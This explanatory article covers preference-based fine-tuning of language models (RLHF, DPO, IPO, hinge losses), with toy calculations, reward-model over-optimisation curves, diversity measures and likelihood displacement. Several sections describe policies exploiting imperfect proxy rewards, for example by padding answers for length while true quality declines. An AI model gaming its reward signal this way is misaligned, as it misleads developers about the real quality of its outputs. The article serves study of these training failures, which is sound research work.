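# Over-optimisation and loss of output diversity in preference-based fine-tuning of language models

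## What does preference-based fine-tuning do to a language model's output probabilities?

Preference-based fine-tuning is a stage in training language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. People or another model compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. An algorithm then adjusts the language model to produce more answers of the preferred kind. Developers like the method because choosing between two summaries takes less effort than writing a good one. The method has two well-known side effects. If training goes too far, the real quality of the answers can stall or fall while the training signal still improves, which researchers call over-optimisation. The answers can also become less varied, so that a user who asks the same question ten times gets much the same answer each time. Both effects are changes in the probabilities that the model assigns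 to possible answers.

### A model as a distribution over answers

Given a prompt and the answer so far, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The program running the model draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws a marker that ends the answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 make an answer with probability 0.18. For any prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers. In preference training, the model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Below, π(y) is the probability that the policy assigns to answer y for a fixed prompt.

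The product of several hundred small probabilities is awkward to handle, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. This sum is the answer's log-likelihood, about −1.71 for the three-token answer above. It is never positive, and values closer to zero mean a more probable answer. Long answers have lower totals because they contain more tokens, so *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) tracks the average log-likelihood per token during training.

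Before training on preference comparisons, developers usually run supervised fine-tuning. They collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model to raise the log-likelihood of those answers, token by token. The resulting model normally serves as the reference model. Preference training starts from it, and a penalty keeps the trained model close to it. Below, π₀(y) denotes the reference model's probabilities.

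A toy case will serve for the rest of the section. A user asks for a name for a grey cat, and the reference model can give only four answers: Smoky with probability 0.4, Ash with 0.3, Misty with 0.2 and Pebble with 0.1. Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is:

H = −Σ π(y) log₂ π(y)

Four equally probable names would have an entropy of 2 bits, and a model that always answers Smoky would have an entropy of 0. The reference model's entropy is 1.85 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of answers. For the reference model this is 3.6, which means its distribution is about as varied as an even choice among 3.6 names.

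### From comparisons to a reward

To learn from comparisons, an algorithm needs some assumption about how raters choose. Most methods use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score r(y), the reward, and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between two scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

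Here σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Suppose the names have rewards of 1 for Smoky, 0.5 for Ash, 0.5 for Misty and 0 for Pebble. Smoky is then preferred to Pebble in 73% of comparisons, Ash to Pebble in 62%, and Ash to Misty in 50%. Adding the same constant to all four rewards would not change these percentages.

Nobody observes the rewards, so developers estimate them. In the standard procedure, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it, the fine-tuned model generates pairs of answers and raters mark one of each pair as preferred (y⁺) and the other as rejected (y⁻). A second network, the reward model, is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to minimise the average of

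−log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))

over all the pairs. The loss is small when the reward model scores the preferred answer well above the rejected one, and large when it gets the order wrong. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the policy to produce answers that this reward model scores highly.

The reward model's score is a proxy for the quality that developers actually want. Goodhart's law states that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", though it doesn't specify how a particular measure will fail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) write that researchers have often cited the law as a core shortcoming of RLHF, because optimising a learned and imperfect reward amplifies its flaws. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model with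 11 billion parameters on comparisons of summaries, and it agreed with the raters on 71% of held-out pairs. Part of the remaining disagreement reflects differences among people, since two raters agreed with each other only 68% of the time in the project that collected those comparisons. The policy therefore trains against a score that often differs from what a given reader would choose.

### The penalised objective and its solution

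Training the policy on reward alone would lead it to give the best-scoring answer every time, in this case Smoky with probability 1, because that earns the highest possible average reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

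RLHF therefore usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The policy maximises

average of r(y) − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where the average runs over the policy's own answers. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues include the penalty because it keeps the policy among the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and because it preserves variety.

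In the cat example with β = 0.5, the reference model has an average reward of 0.65 and no penalty. A policy that always answers Smoky has a reward of 1 but a divergence of 0.92, so its total is 0.54, which is worse than leaving the reference model unchanged. The policy with the highest total lies between these two, and a short derivation gives it exactly.

1. Write both terms as a single average: Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))].
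2. Divide by −β, which turns the maximum into a minimum. The task is now to minimise Σ π(y) [log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − r(y)/β].
3. Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the bracket equals the logarithm of π(y) divided by π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).
4. The quantities π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) are positive but do not add up to 1. Call their sum Z and divide each of them by it. The result is a proper probability distribution, π\*.
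5. The expression to minimise is now KL(π‖π\*) − log Z. The policy has no influence on Z, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same.

The best policy is therefore

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Korbak and colleagues read this as a Bayesian update in which the reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior.

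With β = 0.5, the factors are 7.39 for Smoky, 2.72 for Ash and Misty, and 1 for Pebble. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities and dividing by the sum of the products, 4.41, gives 0.67 for Smoky, 0.18 for Ash, 0.12 for Misty and 0.02 for Pebble. This policy has an average reward of 0.82, or 0.74 after subtracting the penalty. With β = 0.1, the same rewards give Smoky a probability of 0.99. Only the ratio r/β enters the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. A later section discusses whether the formula makes narrow outputs unavoidable.

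Real training only approximates this solution. A language model has too many possible answers for anyone to compute Z, so RLHF samples answers, scores them and adjusts the policy step by step, commonly with proximal policy optimisation. Some current pipelines also drop the KL penalty at certain stages. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released the checkpoints from every stage. Its main versions go through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning without a KL penalty on tasks with checkable answers.

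### Training on comparisons without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced, uses the formula for the best policy backwards. If a reward determines a policy, then a policy also reveals the reward for which it would be the best. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

The awkward term is Z. But the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Putting the remaining expression into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

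−log σ(β log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)))

The policy can now learn from a fixed dataset of comparisons, without a reward model or sampling during training. The implicit reward of an answer is β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), which is positive if training has made the answer more probable than under the reference model and negative if less probable.

We can check this with the cat names, using the policy for β = 0.5 and a comparison in which a rater preferred Ash to Pebble. Ash's probability has fallen from 0.30 to 0.18, which gives an implicit reward of −0.24. Pebble's has fallen from 0.10 to 0.02, which gives −0.74. The difference is 0.5, which equals the difference between the original rewards. Although both names have become less likely, the loss on this pair has dropped from 0.69 at the start of training to 0.47, because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards.

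Each training step pushes the log-likelihood of the preferred answer, y⁺, up and that of the rejected answer, y⁻, down. Each pair is weighted by σ(r̂(y⁻) − r̂(y⁺)), where r̂ is the implicit reward. The weight is near 1 when r̂ ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin, and near 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the model degenerate. Even with the upward push, the preferred answer's probability may not rise, because all answers share the same network parameters and their probabilities must sum to 1, so pushes on other answers can outweigh it.

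DPO is one of a family of methods called direct alignment algorithms, and two others appear in many of the experiments. In the DPO loss, β multiplies the gap Δ = log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)).

- DPO minimises −log σ(βΔ), which keeps falling, ever more slowly, as the gap widens.
- Identity preference optimisation (IPO) minimises (Δ − 1/(2β))², which is smallest at one particular gap and penalises anything wider.
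- The hinge loss is max(0, δ − log π(y⁺) + log π(y⁻)), which stops pushing once the preferred answer leads by a margin δ.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduced IPO to address the problem of answers that win every comparison in the data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a certain win requires an infinite difference in reward, which no finite penalty can offset. In the paper's simplest case, there are two answers, the reference model gives them equal probability, and the same one is always preferred. DPO drives the preferred answer's probability to 1 whatever the value of β, whereas IPO with β = 1 stops at 0.62. Such data can arise even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer one answer but the dataset holds only one comparison, whichever answer wins it will appear to be everyone's preference.

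The hinge loss comes from Zhao and colleagues. They compare the policy's raw log-likelihoods in the hinge term, without a reference model, and add a supervised loss to keep the policy near its starting point. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues instead apply the hinge to βΔ, which depends directly on the reference model. Results for "the hinge loss" in different papers may therefore come from somewhat different training methods.

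### Measuring diversity

Output diversity has at least two senses. Per-input diversity is the variety among answers to one prompt, and cross-input diversity is the variety among answers to different prompts. A model that always suggests Smoky for a grey cat and Rex for a brown dog has no per-input diversity, though its answers differ from prompt to prompt. If a model opens every reply with the same sentence, it loses cross-input diversity even if the names that follow vary. In preference training, mode collapse means that the policy concentrates probability on a few of the acceptable answers.

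In the toy example, we can calculate per-input diversity directly from the probabilities. Four draws from the reference model yield 2.6 different names on average. This average falls to 2.0 with β = 0.5 and to 1.03 with β = 0.1, where all four draws are nearly always Smoky. The effective number of answers falls from 3.6 to 2.5 and then to 1.06.

Real answers run to hundreds of tokens and almost never repeat word for word, so counting distinct answers is no use for measuring diversity. Researchers instead sample several answers to the same prompt and measure how much they overlap. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt and used several such measures.

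The distinct n-gram measure tracks variety of wording by counting the different n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) in the batch. Longer texts contain more different n-grams by chance, so the expectation-adjusted version divides the count by the number expected from random draws from the vocabulary, which is V · (1 − ((V − 1)/V)ᵀ) for T draws from V possibilities. Karouzos and colleagues average the result over n-grams of one to five tokens.

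Embedding distance is meant to measure how much a set of answers varies in meaning. A separate network turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. It is near 0 when the answers are nearly interchangeable and near 1 when they have little in common.

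The Vendi Score converts those similarities into an effective number of distinct answers. It divides the similarity matrix by the number of answers, computes the entropy of the resulting eigenvalues, and takes the exponential. For sixteen answers, the score ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 16 if they are completely unrelated. Two answers with a cosine similarity of 0.8 count as 1.38 answers. Because the score and the distance use the same embeddings, agreement between them does not independently confirm either result.

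Shi and colleagues measure per-input diversity by computing the entropy over the ten most probable next tokens, which takes less compute than sampling a batch of answers. This entropy measures the model's uncertainty at each step, which can differ from the variety among its finished answers. For example, a model that splits its probability between synonyms such as "big" and "large" at each step has high token entropy, but its answers all say the same thing in different words. Shi and colleagues measure cross-input diversity by counting distinct n-grams across the answers to different prompts.

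A claim that a model "lost diversity" is hard to interpret without knowing which measure fell, because the choice of measure can change the finding. On a story-writing task, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 had far more varied wording than the base model it was trained from, with the n-gram measure rising from 0.23 to 0.80. Over the same training, the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the trained models express the same content in varied language. The two kinds of measure can also agree. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), which proposes a measure based on how surprising each further answer is after the earlier ones, followed an older open model, OLMo-2-7B, through RLHF and found the same loss of diversity on the n-gram measure, the embedding measure and the new one.

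### Likelihood, concentration and score

Experiments on preference training report three quantities that are easy to confuse. The first is the likelihood the policy assigns to the preferred answers in the training data, and the second is how concentrated the policy's output distribution is, measured by entropy. The third is the proxy score, which is the average reward in RLHF and the gap in implicit reward between preferred and rejected answers in a direct alignment algorithm. The table shows all three for the cat names, using average reward as the proxy score and assuming that Ash is the preferred answer in the training data. Log-likelihoods use natural logarithms.

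| Policy | Smoky | Ash | Misty | Pebble | Log-likelihood of Ash | Entropy (bits) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −1.20 | 1.85 | 0.65 |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.02 | −1.69 | 1.33 | 0.82 |
| Best policy, β = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.30 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Smoky and Ash swapped | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.92 | 1.85 | 0.60 |
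| Nearly always Ash | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.06 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Even spread | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.39 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

Optimising the reward concentrates the policy and makes Ash, the preferred answer in the training data, less likely, because Smoky has a higher reward and takes probability from it. Copying the training data also concentrates the policy, but it makes Ash more likely and lowers the reward. Swapping the two leading names changes the likelihood and the reward but leaves the entropy unchanged. Spreading probability evenly across the names makes Ash less likely, as the best policies do, but makes the outputs more varied. So when preferred answers become less likely, the outputs may be more or less varied, and the reward may be higher or lower.

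None of the columns shows whether the cat's owner likes the name. Researchers usually estimate quality separately with a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a human or an AI judge prefers the model's answer to a competitor's. Shi and colleagues use a similar measure called win probability. A reward model scores both answers, and σ of the difference in scores gives the chance that their model's answer wins. They plot this against the likelihood of the preferred answers to see whether the two rise together. Because the judge is a reward model, win probability is only an estimate of what people would prefer.

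## Can optimising a preference signal make a model worse?

Optimising a preference signal can make a model worse, and the decline often follows a regular curve. As a policy moves away from the reference model, its real quality rises, levels off and then falls, while the score that training optimises keeps rising. To plot this curve, researchers need a second, more trustworthy score that training never uses. Human ratings are hard to use for this because researchers would need them at many points along many training runs, and small differences in quality only show up after a large number of ratings.

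### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got round the cost by simulating the raters. The three OpenAI researchers took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, and treated its score as the truth. They called it the gold reward model. The experiment had four steps:

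1. A GPT-3 model, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, generated pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions.
2. The researchers labelled whichever answer had the higher gold score as preferred. This gave them 100,000 comparisons, of which they held back 10% for testing.
3. They trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

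The researchers optimised against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers and the user gets the one the proxy scores highest. This leaves the policy's parameters unchanged, and a larger n means stronger optimisation. Reinforcement learning updates the parameters, and more training steps mean stronger optimisation. For both methods, the researchers measured the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for n = 16 and 10 for n = 60,000. They set the KL penalty to zero in most of the reinforcement learning runs.

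One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, the highest-scoring of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The highest-scoring of 30,000 described a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. So the gold model makes mistakes too, and "real quality" in this experiment means agreement with a larger reward model.

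### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues wrote their results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. They shifted and rescaled the scores so that the starting policy averages 0 and gold scores have a variance of 1. The average gold score R then follows

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and on the method of optimisation. This β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient β in RLHF and DPO. Roughly, α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably doesn't hold at the very start of training.

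For best-of-n sampling, the slope is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at a peak of height α²/(4β) where d = α/(2β). With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 and an n of about 147. A better proxy with β = 0.2 moves the peak to a divergence of 6.25 and an n of about 1,400.

| n | KL divergence | d | Gold score, β = 0.25 | Gold score, β = 0.2 |
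|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

Most of the gain comes early. With the weaker proxy, 16 answers give 90% of the best attainable score, and the remaining 10% requires another 131. After the peak, the gold score declines slowly as n grows and would return to its starting level only at about 24 million answers.

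For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at a KL divergence of 7.4. Lowering β to 0.4 moves it to 20. Because d at the peak grows exponentially with α/β, a modest improvement in the proxy can allow much more training before quality falls.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the downturn by itself. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects equally for quality and noise, so the gold score rises half as much as the proxy score but never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving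 the answers.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies did better. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, one value of α worked for all proxy sizes, and β alone accounted for the differences, falling as the proxy grew.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over a set of comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons gave a much higher score. Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple formula for the effect of data.

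Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. Their argument treats alignment as picking a good answer from a large pool whose gold rewards follow a bell curve. The best of N random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ lies at most about σ√(2 log N) above the average. A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M answers and, under their assumptions, carries no information about the others. The KL budget K, meaning the largest divergence that the developers allow, sets a second ceiling of σ√(2K). The attainable gain is therefore roughly proportional to

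√min(K, log M)

A budget much larger than log M, where M is the number of comparisons, adds risk without adding gain. Increasing M from a thousand to a million doubles log M, so it doubles the useful budget but raises the attainable gain by only about 41%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain and a curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the data can't distinguish between these two forms. Curves in √M and M explained 80.3% and 57.1%. The study selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool and trained no policies, so the formula still needs to be tested in reinforcement learning.

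Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that size had little effect on over-optimisation. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

The results on the KL penalty were the hardest to reconcile with standard practice. A stronger penalty made the runs settle at a smaller divergence, but the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without it, so the penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping early. Penalised runs also reached a higher proxy score at the same divergence, which made the proxy look more reliable than it was. The researchers warned that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings, and theoretical work has since examined when such a penalty can fail.

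Another option is to collect fresh comparisons from the current policy and retrain the reward model. If the coefficients stay the same from round to round, splitting a given distance d into k rounds adds β · d · log k to the final gold score, so each extra round adds less than the one before. The simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) fit this pattern. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvements began to level off after three rounds.

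### The same hump without a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in direct alignment algorithms such as DPO, even though these have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They trained models from the open Pythia family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts using the TL;DR dataset of 92,000 pairs of summaries. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model for one epoch (one pass through the data) with DPO, IPO or the hinge loss, which they call SLiC, at seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with human-written ones.

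For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a small β, which constrains the model only loosely, most runs reached their best win rate within the first 25% of the epoch and then got worse. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation and reached lower divergences at the same β, as expected from a loss that penalises gaps wider than its target. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

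This effect of size can be reconciled with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger policies over-optimise just as much as smaller ones, if over-optimisation depends on the size of the proxy rather than the policy. In a direct alignment algorithm, the policy supplies the implicit reward, so a larger policy is also a larger proxy.

Gao's reinforcement learning formula, with the win rate in place of the gold score, fitted the new data well. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as Gao's formula, and Gao and colleagues used that form for best-of-n sampling. The experiment therefore supports a win rate that rises and then falls as d increases, but it does not settle the exact shape of the curve.

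The cause of over-optimisation is less clear in methods that have no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues argue that a finite set of comparisons allows the policy to assign probability to answers that nobody has compared.

Newer studies have found the decline in somewhat larger models. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons between answers from many language models. With DPO, the win rate against the starting model rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. Their remedy is to train several copies on separate parts of the data and favour answers to which all the copies assign high probability. With enough copies, win rates rose and then held steady. This suggests that much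 of the decline comes from models learning quirks of their particular sample of comparisons.

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through post-training, on the Reddit summaries for four epochs. They found their own variant of DPO more robust to over-optimisation than DPO. The variant tightens the constraint on an answer as that answer's probability falls below what it was under the reference model.

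Other runs showed no decline. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared DPO with RLHF on a dataset of conversations that people had rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. The DPO win rate peaked and fell, but in the RLHF run, which used a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, the reward and the win rate rose together over the whole range tested. The RLHF run may have stopped before its peak, so it doesn't refute Gao's curve, but it shows that a developer can train for a useful length of time without reaching the downturn. DPO was the more efficient method early on, with a higher win rate than GRPO at small divergences.

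The coefficient β is an unreliable way to control how far the policy moves in DPO. Rafailov and colleagues treated their seven values of β as seven KL budgets. But *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) reports a fine-grained sweep in which the final divergence was largest at a β between 0.0025 and 0.003 and smaller on either side. In the DPO loss, β also scales the size of each update, so at a fixed learning rate a very small β can slow training instead of letting the policy move further. Developers who want to know how far a policy has moved need to measure the divergence itself.

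### Accuracy on comparisons does not show when to stop

The usual safeguard against overfitting, stopping when performance on held-out data gets worse, can miss over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues compared the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking held-out pairs with the model's win rate. They found little or no relationship for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. Training loss was no better a guide to win rate.

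In a single DPO run, He and colleagues saw accuracy on held-out pairs keep improving while the win rate fell. Barla and colleagues found that the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was not the best one. Held-out pairs contain answers from the original dataset, but users read answers generated by the trained model. A model can therefore get better at ranking the dataset's answers while its own answers get worse.

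Separate reward models have a similar problem. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a perfectly accurate reward model was worse for training a 2.8-billion-parameter policy than some less accurate ones. This was because it gave the policy's answers nearly identical scores, so each update contained little information about which answers to favour.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied this question by using language models to judge short stories. Their gold judge had 32 billion parameters and learned from Reddit votes. They trained smaller judges on its verdicts. Some of these judges gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. Each judge then supervised online DPO, in which the policy keeps generating new pairs of stories and learns from the judge's choices.

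The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on existing human-written stories more often than the verdict-only judges did. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak on the gold judge's rating, an Elo score like those used in chess. They also lost fewer points between the peak and the end of training, 60 on average against 130 for policies trained with reasoning judges. In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy rose to 803 points and then fell to 501. At the same step, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge of the same size, which had no training on the gold verdicts, scored 542. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so the experiment can't show that reasoning itself caused the difference.

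In the same study, the effect of policy size depended on the type of judge. With reasoning judges, a policy of 8 billion parameters reached the highest gold rating, but it peaked at about step 130, compared with step 320 for a policy of 4 billion. With verdict-only judges, larger policies did better. The loosest constraint also gave the best results, with the peak gold rating rising from 357 points at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002. Whether a loose constraint does harm therefore depends on how good the judge remains as the policy's answers change, and on how long training continues.

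### Length as a shortcut

Length is the best-known feature that policies exploit, because raters often prefer longer answers. Rafailov and colleagues tested whether it explains why quality rises and then falls during optimisation by adding a length correction to the DPO objective. Models trained with the correction still over-optimised, perhaps more than before, so length can't be the whole cause.

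They also fitted a straight line to implicit reward against answer length and measured how much of the variation in reward it explained. Length explained a much larger share for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones, and a larger share under tight KL budgets than under loose ones. They hypothesise that a model with little capacity or a tight KL budget relies on the simplest feature that separates good answers from bad. A tight constraint can therefore limit over-optimisation and still leave the policy relying on a crude proxy for quality.

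Large reward models seem harder to exploit in this way. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. With the smallest, the policy raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers. Answer lengths stayed much more stable with the largest reward model, which also produced the highest scores on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, even after a correction for style. This extends Gao's finding about proxy size to reward models more than twenty times as large as the biggest proxy in the original study.

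### How far to trust the judges

There is strong evidence that over-optimisation occurs, because it recurs across algorithms, datasets and research groups, but much weaker evidence on where it begins. Most of the policies in these experiments have 8 billion parameters or fewer, far below the leading commercial models. The main results of Rafailov and colleagues come from a single summarisation task, although they saw similar curves with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on conversations. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a pattern across many runs is stronger evidence than a small drop in any one of them.

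The judges are also proxies for what people want. Gao and colleagues point out that their design measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold labels, and leaves out the gap between those labels and what people want, for example when raters choose an answer that only appears to meet their request. If the judge and the proxy share a bias, such as one towards long answers, the measured curve will keep rising after readers have stopped noticing any improvement.

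Raychev and colleagues checked their main result with a second, larger judge, which preferred the stories from the verdict-only runs in 42 of 80 comparisons. That is compatible with no difference. In one of the settings where the verdict-only judge had done better, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line when its rating peaked. A judge that sees only two stories for one prompt at a time can't penalise repetition across the full set of stories.

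## Does making preferred answers more likely improve a model?

Making preferred answers more likely improves some models and harms others. During DPO training, the probability of the preferred answers often falls, because the loss depends only on the gap between preferred and rejected answers. Many developers treat this as a fault and add a term to the loss to keep the preferred answers probable. This tends to help when the preferred answers are correct solutions, as in mathematics. For open-ended requests, the best results usually come when the preferred answers are moderately likely.

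### Holding the likelihood up

The usual addition is a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term on the preferred answer:

loss = DPO loss − λ log π(y⁺)

The second part is the supervised fine-tuning loss, weighted by λ. DPO's gradient on a pair shrinks as the gap between the two implicit rewards widens, but the extra term keeps making the preferred answer more likely however wide the gap becomes.

When Meta trained Llama 3.1 with direct preference optimisation (DPO), it added a loss term that raises the likelihood of preferred answers, with a weight of 0.2. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the term stabilised training by preserving the format of the model's answers and preventing the log-probability of preferred answers from falling. NVIDIA had the same problem with a 340-billion-parameter model, according to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). DPO steadily lowered the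 likelihood of both answers in a pair, even when the preferred one was good. When training ran long, a gain on one benchmark usually came with a loss on another. NVIDIA added the term with a weight between 0.00001 and 0.001, and used a reward model to select pairs with high-quality preferred answers so that the model would not learn to copy poor ones.

NVIDIA's weights are far smaller than Meta's, but NVIDIA also used a small β, between 0.0003 and 0.003, and the strength of DPO's push depends on β. At the start of training, DPO pushes the preferred answer's log-likelihood up with a strength of β/2, here 0.00015 to 0.0015. If the extra term sums over tokens as the DPO loss does, a weight near the top of NVIDIA's range roughly matches that push.

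Meta's term resembles one from earlier work on mathematics. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on its own correct and incorrect solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Plain DPO lowered the log-probability of the correct solutions, but DPO with the NLL term did not. The term also improved accuracy over plain DPO, and several rounds of training with it raised accuracy from 55.6% to 81.6%. Supervised training on the correct solutions alone made the incorrect ones more probable too, which suggests that training also needs to contrast the two.

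DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, intervenes more selectively. Shi and colleagues describe it as adding a penalty that keeps the preferred answer's likelihood high relative to the reference model. A penalty of this kind is proportional to max(0, log π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁺)). It is zero while the preferred answer is at least as probable as it was at the start, and grows as the probability falls below that level.

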